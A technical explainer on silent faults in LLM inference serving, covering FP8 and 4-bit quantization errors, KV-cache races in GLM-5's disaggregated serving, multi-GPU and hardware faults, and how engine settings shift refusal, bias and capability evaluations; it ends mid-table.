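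A much larger failure affected FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues tested whether a model could find one item hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens. It succeeded 91% of the time with attention in BF16, but only 13% with the KV cache and attention in FP8. vLLM had already offered the FP8 option for some time.

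According to NVIDIA's documentation, the matrix units on these chips add up FP8 products in FP32, but in practice the intermediate totals lose precision when a sum has many terms. Attention takes a weighted sum over all earlier tokens, so the number of terms grows with the length of the text, and the errors became drastic at 100,000 terms or more. The fix moves partial totals into a true FP32 register during the sum, which brought accuracy back to 89%. It also slows prefill for some models, and operators can switch it off to regain speed, which can bring the fault back. Blackwell, the next generation of GPUs, doesn't need the fix.

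### KV caches with unsuitable scales

Keys and values need scales too. The FP8 variant that vLLM uses holds numbers up to 448, so the engine divides each key and value by a scale before storing it and multiplies by the same scale when reading it back. vLLM's *quantized kvcache* explains that every scale is 1.0 without calibration. The code in vLLM's *kv cache* logs a warning about possible accuracy problems if attention runs in FP8 with these uncalibrated scales.

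A scale of 1.0 often works anyway, because a floating-point format keeps roughly the same relative precision over a wide range. Only values above 448 or below about 0.016 in magnitude have larger relative errors than usual.

Estimating the scale from unrepresentative data can do more harm. *FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug* (viplismism, 2026) describes a vLLM server for Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text. The operator had turned on the FP8 cache and the `--calculate-kv-scales` flag, and the model began to answer only with exclamation marks.

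The flag made vLLM calculate the scales during the first request and keep them for all later ones. For keys, the scale was the largest absolute value divided by 200. If the largest key in the first request was 5.0, the scale was 0.025, and the cache could hold nothing above 448 × 0.025 = 11.2. A later request with an image might produce keys of 15.3, 18.7 and 12.1, and the engine would store all three as 11.2. The GPU instruction that converts the numbers clips those above the limit without raising an error.

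The clipping follows directly from the code, but it is less certain that clipping causes the exclamation marks. viplismism argues that identical values can make a normalization step take the square root of a slightly negative number, producing NaN ("not a number"), which then spreads through the calculation. The demonstration uses LayerNorm, but Qwen3's text layers use RMSNorm, which averages squares and so can't produce a negative number. The exclamation mark is token number 0 in Qwen's vocabulary, so invalid logits from any source could explain its appearance in the output.

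Because the scales depend on the first request, two servers with identical settings can behave differently, and a restart may remove the fault or bring it back. An operator can avoid this by leaving the flag off or by calibrating the scales on a dataset that resembles the real traffic, including its images. vLLM supports this calibration through the LLM Compressor tool.

The default, uncalibrated scales also lowered Kimi-K2.5's scores slightly across the range of text lengths that Kübler and colleagues tested. The error bands overlapped, but the researchers judged the drop systematic because the scores shifted consistently downward. vLLM's documentation describes this setting, so the drop counts as expected loss rather than an engine fault, although calibration may recover some of it.

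### Files that don't match the engine

Some faults arise before the engine computes anything. In TensorRT-LLM issue 1303, which Liu and colleagues describe, someone converted a model with INT8 precision and then used it with a BF16 engine. The engine ran and produced wrong tokens. The conversion and the engine need the same precision setting, and a check at load time could enforce this.

SGLang's issue 4434 involved a similar mismatch. A one-billion-parameter Llama model lost accuracy in a mode that uses FP8 for both weights and activations, because the engine had loaded 16-bit weights without quantizing them. The loader has to quantize such weights itself or reject the file.

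Besides the eight silent conversion errors, Liu and colleagues counted 14 cases in which a converter wrote an incomplete or misconfigured model. In one of these, TensorRT-LLM issue 1245, the tools failed to produce a complete 4-bit file with AWQ, a common quantization method.

A quantized model can be faulty even if all its weights are right. In August 2026 Unsloth, which publishes quantized versions of open models, released an NVFP4 version of Qwen3.8-27B on the day the model came out. A user's post, *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4 on a single DGX Spark*, reports that a packaging bug in the tokenizer silently cut every prompt off at 2,048 tokens. Short questions worked normally, but the model never received the rest of a long document. Unsloth uploaded a corrected version, which anyone with the first one needs to download. This fault should be visible in the prompt token count that an engine reports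 with each reply, because the count would never exceed 2,048.

### The three-way test

Running the same prompts in three ways separates the expected loss from most of these faults:

| Run | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | The unquantized model in high precision | 0.18 |
| Expanded weights | Each stored integer times its scale, followed by ordinary high-precision arithmetic | 0.20 |
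| Real kernel | The stored integers, processed by the kernel used in service | 0.10 |

Every run should process the same tokens. Comparing logits or intermediate results is better than comparing generated text, because correct runs can produce different text when two tokens are nearly tied.

The gap between the results with the original weights and with the expanded weights is the error from rounding. If it is much larger than normal for the format, the quantization method is poor or the file is wrong. The mismatched scales in Chen's experiment would widen this gap even if the kernel were perfect. The gap between the results with the expanded weights and with the real kernel should be no larger than numerical noise, so a larger one suggests a bug in the kernel or in the code that prepares its input.

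EKKA's error ratio can help set the limit for noise, since Gu and colleagues found that it usually stays near 1 for correct components of FP8 models too.

Owners of NVIDIA's desktop Blackwell GPUs have made a similar comparison. *SM120 (RTX PRO 6000) NVFP4 MoE Performance Report* describes a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights that worked correctly with the Marlin kernel, which expands the 4-bit weights to FP16 before multiplying, but produced garbage with kernels meant to compute directly in 4 bits. All 80 fast variants of one such kernel had failed at startup, and the engine fell back on others, some of which returned wrong numbers. *Marlin Fix*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, recommends forcing the engine to use Marlin and names several other affected models.

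Marlin is a convenient stand-in for the expanded weights, but it can have faults of its own, such as the overflow in issue 33560. The model card for *Qwen3 8B NVFP4* also warns that vLLM may choose Marlin over the native 4-bit kernel, depending on the software and settings. A tester who doesn't check the log could therefore run the expanded weights twice and wrongly conclude that the native kernel is fine.

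### Where the test fails

The test assumes that the kernel rounds only the weights. If the kernel also rounds activations, its results will differ from those computed with the expanded weights even when it has no bug. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, compares three versions with the same 4-bit weights. Relative to BF16, the average over three benchmarks changed by +0.75 points with 16-bit activations, −0.07 with 8-bit activations and −0.74 with 4-bit activations. Comparing the version with 4-bit activations to the one with 16-bit activations would therefore show a gap of about 1.5 points even if neither had a bug.

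The solution is to add a run that rounds the activations by the kernel's own rule, expands them again and does the rest in high precision. An 8-bit KV cache needs the same treatment. Whether a kernel rounds activations can depend on the chip. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* notes that FP8 models run with only their weights in FP8 on NVIDIA's older Ampere GPUs. The same file can therefore give different results on an Ampere and a Hopper GPU even when there is no bug.

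A test can miss errors that fall within the margin it allows for noise. Chen introduced five kinds of mistake into the code that applies the scales and rounds the result. Four passed every check because they changed a BF16 value by at most one step, which a correct kernel may also do. Such small changes may well be harmless, but he didn't measure their effect on the text the model generates.

Scales that are powers of two permit a stricter test, because two correct kernels then have to agree exactly. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a number's exponent, so it adds no rounding error. With such scales and recomputed integers, two of vLLM's kernels gave identical results in all 196 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, compared with only 8 layers with the ordinary scales. Across three model sizes, switching to power-of-two scales changed perplexity by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

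Tests that used only short prompts would have missed the accumulation error on Hopper. Even a long prompt would not reveal the Qwen3.8 bug if all the runs used the faulty tokenizer, since each would get the same shortened text. Memory also limits tests of the largest models. At 16 bits, 397 billion weights take up 794 GB, so a tester may have to compare one layer at a time.

### What correct quantization normally costs

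Judging the gap between the original and the expanded weights requires knowing how much loss is normal. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* collects published results for models with 9 to 20 billion weights, and *K2-Horizon* covers three sizes of one family. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions per benchmark with five random seeds. MMLU in the table is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

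| Format | Model | Change from BF16, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Five models | Within 0.77 on MMLU | *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* |
| INT4 weights | Three models | −0.43 to −1.43 on MMLU, up to about −4 on GSM8K | *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* |
| FP8 | K2-Horizon 7B | −1.2 on average | *K2-Horizon* |
| FP8 | K2-Horizon 32B | +0.1 on average | *K2-Horizon* |
| NVFP4 | K2-Horizon 32B | −1.1 on average | *K2-Horizon* |
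| NVFP4 | K2-Horizon 375B | −0.6 on average | *K2-Horizon* |
| NVFP4 | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.3 on MMLU, −3.8 on GSM8K | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |

Quantizing a model to 8 bits usually lowers benchmark scores by about a point or less. Quantizing to 4 bits tends to lower them more, especially for small models and in mathematics, so a good MMLU score isn't enough to approve a 4-bit model for calculation or programming. These scores don't measure changes in a model's biases or refusals.

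*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes a much larger study by Kurtic and colleagues, which ran over 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion weights. The loss from FP8 was below measurement noise, and the loss from INT8 was 1 to 3%. Models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations often did as well as 8-bit ones.

*Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) reports larger losses from 4-bit weights. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, openPangu-Embedded-7B kept 94.5% to 97.1% of its accuracy under three quantization methods. Adding an 8-bit KV cache changed these figures by at most 0.3 percentage points, but it lowered the figures for two other methods by 1.4 and 1.7 points. A score that looks too low for a 4-bit model may therefore be normal for the quantization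 method used.

Most of these benchmarks are short, and *K2-Horizon* cautions that its results don't establish accuracy at the full context length. More errors can build up over long outputs, but the extra loss with an FP8 cache seems small. Kübler and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on problems whose answers often run to tens of thousands of tokens, and it lost at most 1 to 2 points. Qwen3.5-27B lost at most 0.7 points.

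Llama-3.3-70B kept 97 to 98% of its overall score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct kept about 94 to 98% on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, and its loss was clearer at the longest lengths. All these runs used uncalibrated scales, so calibration might reduce the losses.

Quantizing to 4 bits is riskier when the output is long. *ReplaySSM* (2026) deals with models that carry a compact running state from token to token. Storing this state in 8 bits made no difference beyond noise. With a simple 4-bit version, the loss grew with output length, and part of the loss on GPQA-Diamond came from replies that didn't finish within the token limit.

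*QUASAR* (2026) measures the same failure in models with NVFP4 weights and activations. The share of replies still running after 32,768 tokens depended on how the developers quantized the model. An endless reply from a 4-bit model can therefore be part of the expected loss, though it would normally suggest an engine bug. If the model also fails to stop when run with the expanded weights and with activations rounded by the same rule, the kernel is probably not the cause.

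## GLM-5: faults that appear only under heavy load on many machines

An engineer who suspects a quantization fault can run one prompt in several ways and compare the results. This kind of test found nothing wrong with GLM-5, a large model for programming and other long tasks from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). After Zhipu released the weights and a technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), users reported garbled text, rare characters and repetition in coding agents, programs in which a model reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps. Zhipu's engineers couldn't reproduce any of these problems in an ordinary test environment.

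The company described its investigation in a post, *Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving*. The Chinese version dates from 30 April 2026, according to traeai's *Scaling Pain* (2026). A news summary of the post, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, says that the company handles hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day and that finding the causes took weeks. The engineers eventually simulated production traffic, varied the ratio of prefill to decode machines and raised the load, and about 3 to 5 in every 10,000 requests went wrong.

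### Why single requests looked normal

At 4 failures per 10,000 requests, a tester needs about 7,500 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A benchmark of 500 single-request tasks would have an 18% chance of including a failure, and one bad answer would hardly change the score. A programmer whose agent makes 100 calls in a session would hit the fault in about one session in 25.

Both faults that Zhipu found are races, meaning that the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. In an idle service, copies between machines finish early, and memory that one request frees may stay unused for a while. Under load, copies finish late and the engine reuses freed memory at once. Sending more requests one at a time therefore wouldn't have exposed the faults.

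### Prefill and decode on separate machines

A long prefill can delay replies that the same GPU is already generating. The two phases also have different bottlenecks, computing power for prefill and memory bandwidth for decode. *Callo* (2026), a paper on speculative decoding, explains that many operators therefore run the phases on separate GPUs. The prefill machine processes the prompt and sends the resulting KV cache to the decode machine, which generates the reply.

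The two machines may also use different number formats. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, a post on how the company serves open models, describes a version of GLM 5.2 that uses 8-bit floating-point weights for prefill and 4-bit integer weights for decode. Cloudflare found that the 4-bit model scored within about 0.8 points of the 8-bit one. Still, a tester who runs the whole model in one format on one machine doesn't reproduce this service exactly, even apart from differences in load.

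A handoff problem can slow generation without changing the text. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a GLM-5.2 service on 24 GPUs in which decode took close to 40 milliseconds per token and varied widely. The engineers traced this to how newly transferred requests joined the decode batch. Zhipu's handoff problem was more serious because it changed what the model read.

### A late write into reused memory

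Zhipu's prefill machines send the cache by RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. The receiving processor isn't involved in the write, so it doesn't automatically check whether the memory still belongs to the same request.

The main fault was a conflict over when the decode machine could reuse that memory. Zhipu's fix implies an order of events like this, in which request B is the one that fails:

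| Step | Event | Contents of the memory slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The decode machine reserves a slot for request A | Old data |
| 2 | The prefill machine starts writing A's keys and values into the slot | Part of A |
| 3 | A ends early, for example because the user cancels it, and the decode machine frees the slot | Part of A |
| 4 | The decode machine gives the slot to request B, whose keys and values arrive | B |
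| 5 | The rest of A's delayed write arrives | B, partly overwritten by A |
| 6 | The decode machine generates B's reply from the slot | B, partly overwritten by A |

Every operation succeeds. The network delivers all of A's data to the address it was given, and B's reply comes from the slot that B owns. But the model now attends to a mixture of the two conversations. Request A has already ended, so nobody is waiting for its answer, and the user who gets the bad reply has no connection to request A, which caused it.

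Heavy load makes several of these steps more likely. Long queues lead to more cancelled requests, and a busy network delays writes. When memory is nearly full, the decode machine has to give a freed slot to the next request almost immediately. Coding agents add to the load because their prompts are long, and Zhipu concluded that prefill was a significant bottleneck.

The fix adds a confirmation between steps 3 and 4. When a request ends early, the decode machine notifies the prefill machine and keeps the slot reserved until the prefill machine replies that the slot is safe to reuse. The prefill machine sends this reply only if it never started writing or has finished all its writes.

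*Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* reports that the fix reduced the failure rate from over 0.001% of requests to below 0.0003%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.03% to 0.05% that the engineers measured in their simulation. The summary may have misplaced the decimal point, in which case the rate fell from over 0.1% to below 0.03%. The reduction is about 70% either way, but 100 million requests would produce 300 bad replies at a rate of 0.0003% and 30,000 at 0.03%.

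### Reading the cache before it is ready

The second fault was in HiCache, the part of SGLang that keeps older keys and values outside GPU memory. A coding agent sends much of the same history with every call, so copying the stored keys and values back is faster than computing them again. HiCache also saves time by overlapping the copying with the computation. Once the first layer's data has arrived, the GPU can start on that layer while the rest is still being copied.

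A GPU runs each sequence of operations in its own queue, called a stream. Operations within a stream run in order, but two streams run independently unless the programmer makes one wait for the other. Zhipu's engine had one stream for loading the cache and another for running the model, and nothing guaranteed that the data had arrived before the model used it. The failure would go as follows:

1. The engine reserves GPU memory for a request's stored cache.
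2. The load stream starts copying the data into it.
3. The model's stream reaches the layer and reads the memory, part of which still holds old data.
4. The load stream finishes copying, too late for that layer.

Inspecting the memory afterwards would not reveal the bug, because by then it holds the right data. GLM-5 also has an indexer like the one in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with its own cache. If the indexer reads old data from that cache, it can select the wrong earlier tokens even when the main cache is correct. Zhipu made the model's stream wait, just before the indexer runs, until the load stream has finished loading the indexer's cache. The summary reports that this removed the read-before-ready errors under similar load, but gives no separate failure rate.

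PratikNarola1, a contributor to SGLang, described a related race condition on a branch for GLM-5. GPUs often replay a recorded series of operations, called a CUDA graph, to avoid the overhead of launching each one separately. PratikNarola1 warned that while HiCache loads data, it also updates the page table, which records where each request's cache is stored. A graph replayed during loading could read a half-updated table and look for the cache in the wrong place. The proposed change turns off CUDA graphs until loading is complete.

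Other systems avoid such races by controlling the order of operations. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes one kind of cache copy that runs on the model's own stream, so the GPU performs it in sequence with the model's computation. NVIDIA's Dynamo directs requests to servers that already hold a useful cache. It announces a block copied from the GPU to main memory only after confirming that the copy has finished.

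Cloudflare instead checks that each request still owns its pages of cache memory. Each page has a tag that changes whenever the engine gives the page to another request, and the server records which pages and tags each request expects. If a page's tag doesn't match the record before a decode step, the server aborts the request. In Cloudflare's tests, the check reduced throughput by 0.38% to 0.79%. But the tests used at most eight simultaneous requests, and Cloudflare's production GPUs handle hundreds.

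As Cloudflare describes it, this check would catch a request that reads a page after the engine has given it to another request. It would probably miss the faults at Zhipu. In the table above, B owns the slot and has the right tag when A's late data arrives. In the HiCache fault, the request also owns the right memory, but the data hasn't finished loading into it. Catching either fault requires confirming that the transfers have finished or checking the data itself.

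Zhipu also reduced the pressure on prefill with LayerSplit, in which each GPU stores the cache for only some of the layers and sends it to the other GPUs when they need it. With GLM-5.1 and 90% of the input already cached, throughput rose by between 10% and 132% for requests of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens. Shorter queues should make race conditions less likely. But LayerSplit adds a transfer that must finish before attention starts, so it needs the same kind of synchronization as HiCache.

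### Speculative acceptance as an alarm

Zhipu looked for the rare bad replies using a measurement its engine already produced during speculative decoding. In this technique, a draft model or module that needs little compute proposes several tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them. With greedy decoding, the main model accepts proposals until one differs from its own choice, then adds a token itself. *Callo* notes that a poor draft affects only how many tokens the main model accepts, because the verification step preserves the decoding rule.

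Zhipu's engineers noticed that in replies with garbled text or rare characters, the main model accepted unusually few of the draft model's proposals, which pointed to a mismatched KV cache. The main model was probably continuing a damaged version of the conversation, so its choices no longer matched the draft model's. In repetitive replies, the main model accepted unusually many proposals, because the next word of a loop is easy to guess. Zhipu linked this pattern to degraded attention.

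Its monitor stops a reply in either of two cases:

| Measurement | Limit | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average accepted length | Below 1.4, once the reply is longer than 128 tokens | Garbled text or rare characters |
| Share of proposals accepted | Above 0.96 | Repetition |

If the accepted length includes the token that the main model adds itself, the minimum is 1, and an average of 1.4 means that the main model accepts only two draft tokens in every five passes. A reply of 128 tokens then takes about 91 passes, enough that a few unlucky guesses won't trigger the alarm.

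Healthy requests can cross either limit. Acceptance may be low because the user writes in a language that the draft model handles badly, because a high temperature makes the main model's choices less predictable, or because the operator installed a draft model that doesn't suit the current weights. The draft model's cache can also be out of date while the main model's is fine, which makes the reply slow but still correct. Acceptance may be high because the text is very predictable, as when a coding agent copies out a long file with one small change or a user requests a table full of zeros.

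Because the fault is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If 4 requests in 10,000 are faulty and the monitor catches all of them but also stops 1 in 1,000 healthy requests, about 10 of every 14 requests it stops will be healthy. An operator can check an alarm by running the request again with a newly computed cache. Acceptance should return to normal if the cache was damaged, but will stay about the same if the text is just hard or easy to predict.

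The monitor can also miss damage. Two requests from the same software project may contain similar code, so mixing their caches might still produce fluent text and normal acceptance of draft tokens. Zhipu tuned its limits to its own model and draft, so another operator would need to measure its own normal traffic before setting limits.

### Faults from splitting a model across GPUs

Models of this size don't fit on one GPU, so the engine also has to split the computation across several. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of a layer's weights and computes part of the result, and the GPUs then add their parts in a step called all-reduce. According to the llm-d project, which develops a system for serving models on many machines, GLM-5.2 would need this step twice in every layer.

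Splitting a layer incorrectly across GPUs can produce wrong but plausible numbers. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs (1, 2, 3, 4) by weights of 1, sums the products and adds a constant of 1, which should give 11. If one GPU handles the first two inputs and another the last two, their partial sums are 3 and 7. If each GPU also adds the constant, the total is 12. If eight GPUs each added it, the total would be 18. The code is correct on one GPU, so a developer who tests only a small model on a single GPU will never see the fault.

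GLM-5.2 stores its cache in a compressed form that tensor parallelism can't divide, so when the model runs on eight GPUs, each holds a full copy, and the copies must match. If one copy is out of date, that GPU computes its part of the attention incorrectly, and all-reduce mixes the error into the result for all eight. SGLang's design for HiCache therefore includes a step that keeps the GPUs' cache states consistent.

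llm-d avoids the duplicate caches by placing a mixture-of-experts model's experts on different GPUs and giving each GPU its own share of the requests for attention. The engine then has to send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts, and return the results in the right order with the right weights. If the engine moves an expert but keeps an old entry in its table of locations, tokens will go through the wrong expert. All the experts in a layer normally have the same shape, so the computation runs without an error. Only tokens meant for that expert suffer, which can make the model worse at some subjects and leave others untouched.

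Another fault occurs when GPUs draw different random numbers. In some designs, every GPU in a group picks the next token for itself, which works only if they all have the same random state. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and each GPU chooses "yes" if its random number is below 0.6. If one GPU draws 0.55 and another draws 0.65, they continue with different words, and at the next layer they add together partial results from two different texts. A test at temperature zero won't reveal this, because greedy decoding uses no random numbers. Letting one GPU choose the token and send it to the others prevents the fault.

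Independent copies of a model, by contrast, need different random states. If they all start from the same one, they may give identical answers to the same question, so a researcher who collects ten answers may have the same answer ten times.

Splitting a sum across GPUs can also make it overflow, because FP16 can't hold numbers above 65,504. Suppose two GPUs compute partial sums of 70,000 and −40,000. The total, 30,000, fits in FP16, but if the GPUs convert their parts to FP16 before exchanging them, the first becomes infinity and so does the total. If the code instead clips large values to the limit, the total is 25,504, which looks ordinary but is 15% too low. Exchanging the partial sums in BF16 or FP32, which have far wider ranges, avoids the overflow.

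Faults that depend on the hardware setup can produce wrong text instead of a crash. This happened with Claude's token selector, which combines candidates from many chips, and with ChatGPT's kernels in certain GPU configurations. To look for such faults, a developer can run the same tokens on one, two, four and eight GPUs and compare the logits, using a smaller model of the same design if necessary. Small differences are numerical noise, but an error that grows with every added GPU suggests a fault in the code that divides the work.

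### Silent hardware errors

Sometimes the program is correct but the chip computes the wrong result. A manufacturing defect, ageing or an unstable voltage can make a circuit fail occasionally without reporting an error. Error-correcting memory corrects many errors in stored data, but it doesn't check whether a multiplication was right.

The damage depends on which bit changes. In BF16, the number 1.0 becomes about 1.0078 if the last bit flips, which is no worse than rounding. It becomes 0.5 if the lowest exponent bit flips, and infinity if the highest exponent bit flips. An error in a single calculation affects one request or batch, but a changed bit in a stored weight affects every request that uses the weight until someone reloads the model.

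A software fault normally appears on any machine with the same version, settings and traffic, whereas a hardware fault stays with one device. Operators can therefore check for a hardware fault by recording which GPUs served each suspicious reply. If failures fell at random on 64 GPUs, three in a row would come from the same GPU only about once in 4,000 times. Operators can then move the suspect GPU's work to another machine and run known prompts on the suspect GPU, with fixed batch sizes and kernels that always add in the same order. Under these conditions, the outputs of healthy GPUs of the same type should match to the last bit. Comparing a checksum of the weights in GPU memory with one from a healthy machine will reveal a damaged copy.

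When several GPUs share a layer, the comparison has to come before all-reduce, because afterwards every GPU in the group has the same wrong total. Failures on a single machine can come from an old driver, or from a slow network connection that makes a race more likely there, so they don't prove that the hardware is bad. At Zhipu, changing when the engine reused memory removed about 70% of the failures, and that change wouldn't have repaired a defective chip.

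## Effects on safety behaviour, evaluations and further training

The faults described so far made models less accurate, garbled their text or lost their tool calls. A fault could also change what a model refuses, since refusals depend on the same weights and engine. It could make a safety evaluation misleading if the evaluator tested one setup and users get another. When developers use an inference engine to generate text for further training, a fault can alter the model's weights. There is good evidence that the serving setup changes evaluation scores and can destabilize training, but much weaker evidence that engine bugs have made models less safe.

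### Compressed models that pass refusal tests

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared versions of Qwen3.6-27B at different precisions, using the same prompts and sampling settings. It tested whether the model refused harmful requests and whether it avoided stereotypes in multiple-choice questions. The model also answered open questions in eight languages, and two other language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-8B, judged whether the answers contained stereotypes. Qwen3-8B is a small model from the same family as the one under test.

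| Measurement | 16 bits per weight | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Unbiased multiple-choice answers | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Open answers with a stereotype, according to Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Open answers with a stereotype, according to Qwen3-8B | not run | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

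The compressed versions passed the usual tests, but Claude found a stereotype in about a quarter of their open-ended answers. In one of these answers, the most compressed version claimed in Russian that studies show women have more developed emotional intelligence on average.

Ferrara calls increased bias the main side effect of quantization, but didn't run the open-ended questions on the uncompressed 16-bit model, which may have produced stereotypes just as often. The results do show that refusal and multiple-choice tests miss this kind of bias.

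Whether the bias grew with compression depends on the judge. Qwen3-8B's figure nearly doubled between 5.2 and 1.1 bits, while Claude's stayed roughly flat. Claude's verdicts deserve more weight because, on a smaller set of answers, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85% of the time, while Qwen3-8B's verdicts correlated with neither. On a second benchmark, CEB, both judges found more bias at 2.8 bits than at 5.2. The independent judge's figure rose from 13.5% to 23.0%, which is better evidence of an effect. However, this test also lacks a 16-bit baseline.

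An average can stay the same while individual answers change. Ferrara cites a study by Rath and Maliakkal (2026) in which 3-bit quantization made 6 to 21% of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers stereotypical, and another study in which such changes often cancelled out in the total.

To explain why refusals survive compression, Ferrara treats quantization as random noise in the logits. Suppose the model prefers a safe answer by a margin m, and the noise has a standard deviation σ. The probability that the noise reverses the choice is

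$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit per weight doubles σ. If the margin was six times σ, the chance of a reversal rises from almost zero to about 0.13%. If the margin was equal to σ, it rises from 16% to 31%. Safety training rewards refusals directly, so they probably have wide margins, while avoiding a stereotype in a long answer may have a narrow one. Ferrara doesn't claim that his data prove this, and Claude's nearly identical figures at 2.8 and 1.1 bits don't fit the predicted rise.

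Unlike this noise, a bug can change the logits by far more than a rounding error, and it can push them in the same direction every time. A wide margin therefore offers less protection against a bug than against quantization.

### Changing the batch, engine or template

Numerical noise can occasionally turn a refusal into an answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, kept the weights, prompts and greedy decoding fixed and changed only the batching. On three small models, an automatic scorer reported changes in 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of results on ordinary questions. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed answers and found only 17 real changes in behavior. Most of the others were reworded refusals. This reduced the estimate to about 0.16%, or one prompt in 600, but the lower figure rests on one person's judgment.

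In a larger comparison of 15 models, the automatic scorer found changes in 0 to 2.39% of safety results, depending on the model. More results changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). In a separate test that varied which requests shared a batch, however, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22% of cases that the requests had run together.

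Rounding seems to explain these changes. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose results had changed before, and 22 changed again on standard vLLM. None changed with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size.

Switching engines can have a larger effect. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on five engines and on Hugging Face Transformers, one request at a time. They used JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The attacks' success rate on DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted them consistently, with a success rate of 2% on vLLM. Pape and colleagues didn't trace the cause of the 8.9-point gap, which could be a bug, a default setting or accumulated rounding.

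Bias scores vary between engines too. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei et al., 2026) tested three models of about one billion weights in five frameworks. Gemma 3 1B's results hardly changed, but on StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, up to 48% of Llama 3.2 1B's individual results differed from the baseline. LangChain, a library that adds its own layer of prompt formatting, shifted Llama's scores for facts and bias by an average of 4.9 points. It used the same weights and underlying engine as the baseline, so the difference came from the prompt.

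The template alone can determine whether a fine-tuned model refuses a request. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tuned models with one template and tested them with several. One model complied with 10.83% of the harmful requests in AdvBench under the template it was fine-tuned with, but with none under two others. A fault like the one that shortened Kimi K2's prompts could therefore make refusals more or less frequent.

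### Whether a known bug has weakened refusals

Most of this evidence concerns correct quantization, harmless noise or deliberate changes to the setup. The public accounts of the faults in Claude, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM-5 describe wrong answers, garbled text and lost tool calls. They don't give refusal rates before and after the fixes, so they don't show whether the faults also made the models easier to misuse.

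Pape and colleagues built each prompt themselves and used Ollama's raw mode, which should leave a finished prompt unchanged, but they found that Ollama still added a start marker. Removing the marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by 8.34 points. LMDeploy added a marker to DeepSeek R1 Distill's prompts, which lowered that model's score by 4.70 points. Pape and colleagues measured the marker's effect on mathematics and science questions but did not measure its effect on jailbreaks.

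Some bugs of this kind probably weaken refusals, since the 2024 template experiment shows how much the form of the prompt can matter. But a bug that damages a model's general ability may also make its harmful answers less useful. A test would therefore have to measure both how often the model complies with harmful requests and how useful its answers are.

### What a safety evaluation covers

A safety result holds for the weights, engine and settings that the evaluator tested. If a provider later changes the template or compresses the model further, the old refusal rate may no longer apply.

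An engine can also make a model look less capable than it is, which matters when evaluators test for dangerous skills. DeepSeek R1 Distill scored 78.47% on GSM8K with Transformers but 61.87% with Ollama. Besides adding the start marker, Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points. An evaluator who measured a dangerous skill with the same defaults could conclude that the model was safe to release, and someone else could then run the same weights on a setup that doesn't suppress the skill.

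Some default length limits would invalidate a refusal test. Masoudian and colleagues report that the version of vLLM they used stops after 16 tokens and Hugging Face after 20 if the caller sets no limit, while Ollama has no default limit. On vLLM, the evaluator would see only the first few words of each answer, which may be harmless even if the rest would not have been.

Matching settings is difficult. Masoudian and colleagues tried to remove differences in settings by using greedy decoding everywhere. Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores on vLLM still differed significantly from the baseline on 10 of 11 measures. They attribute this to vLLM's kernels, but they don't list the repetition penalty among their greedy settings. For this model, the default penalty was 1.1 in Hugging Face and 1.0 in vLLM. For the other two models, it was 1.0 in both, and their vLLM results matched the baseline almost exactly.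 An unmatched penalty would explain this pattern better than rounding in vLLM's kernels.

Small differences can also change which of two similar models looks better. With Transformers, Qwen3 4B beat DeepSeek R1 Distill 35.86% to 33.33% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. With LMDeploy, it lost 35.35% to 35.86%, a difference of one answer on the 198-question test. The models ranked in the same order as with Transformers in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark.

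Readers often can't check any of this. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open models locally. Of these, 2,257 came without code, and only 820 of those named the engine. They recommend recording these details:

| How the evaluator runs the model | What to record |
|---|---|
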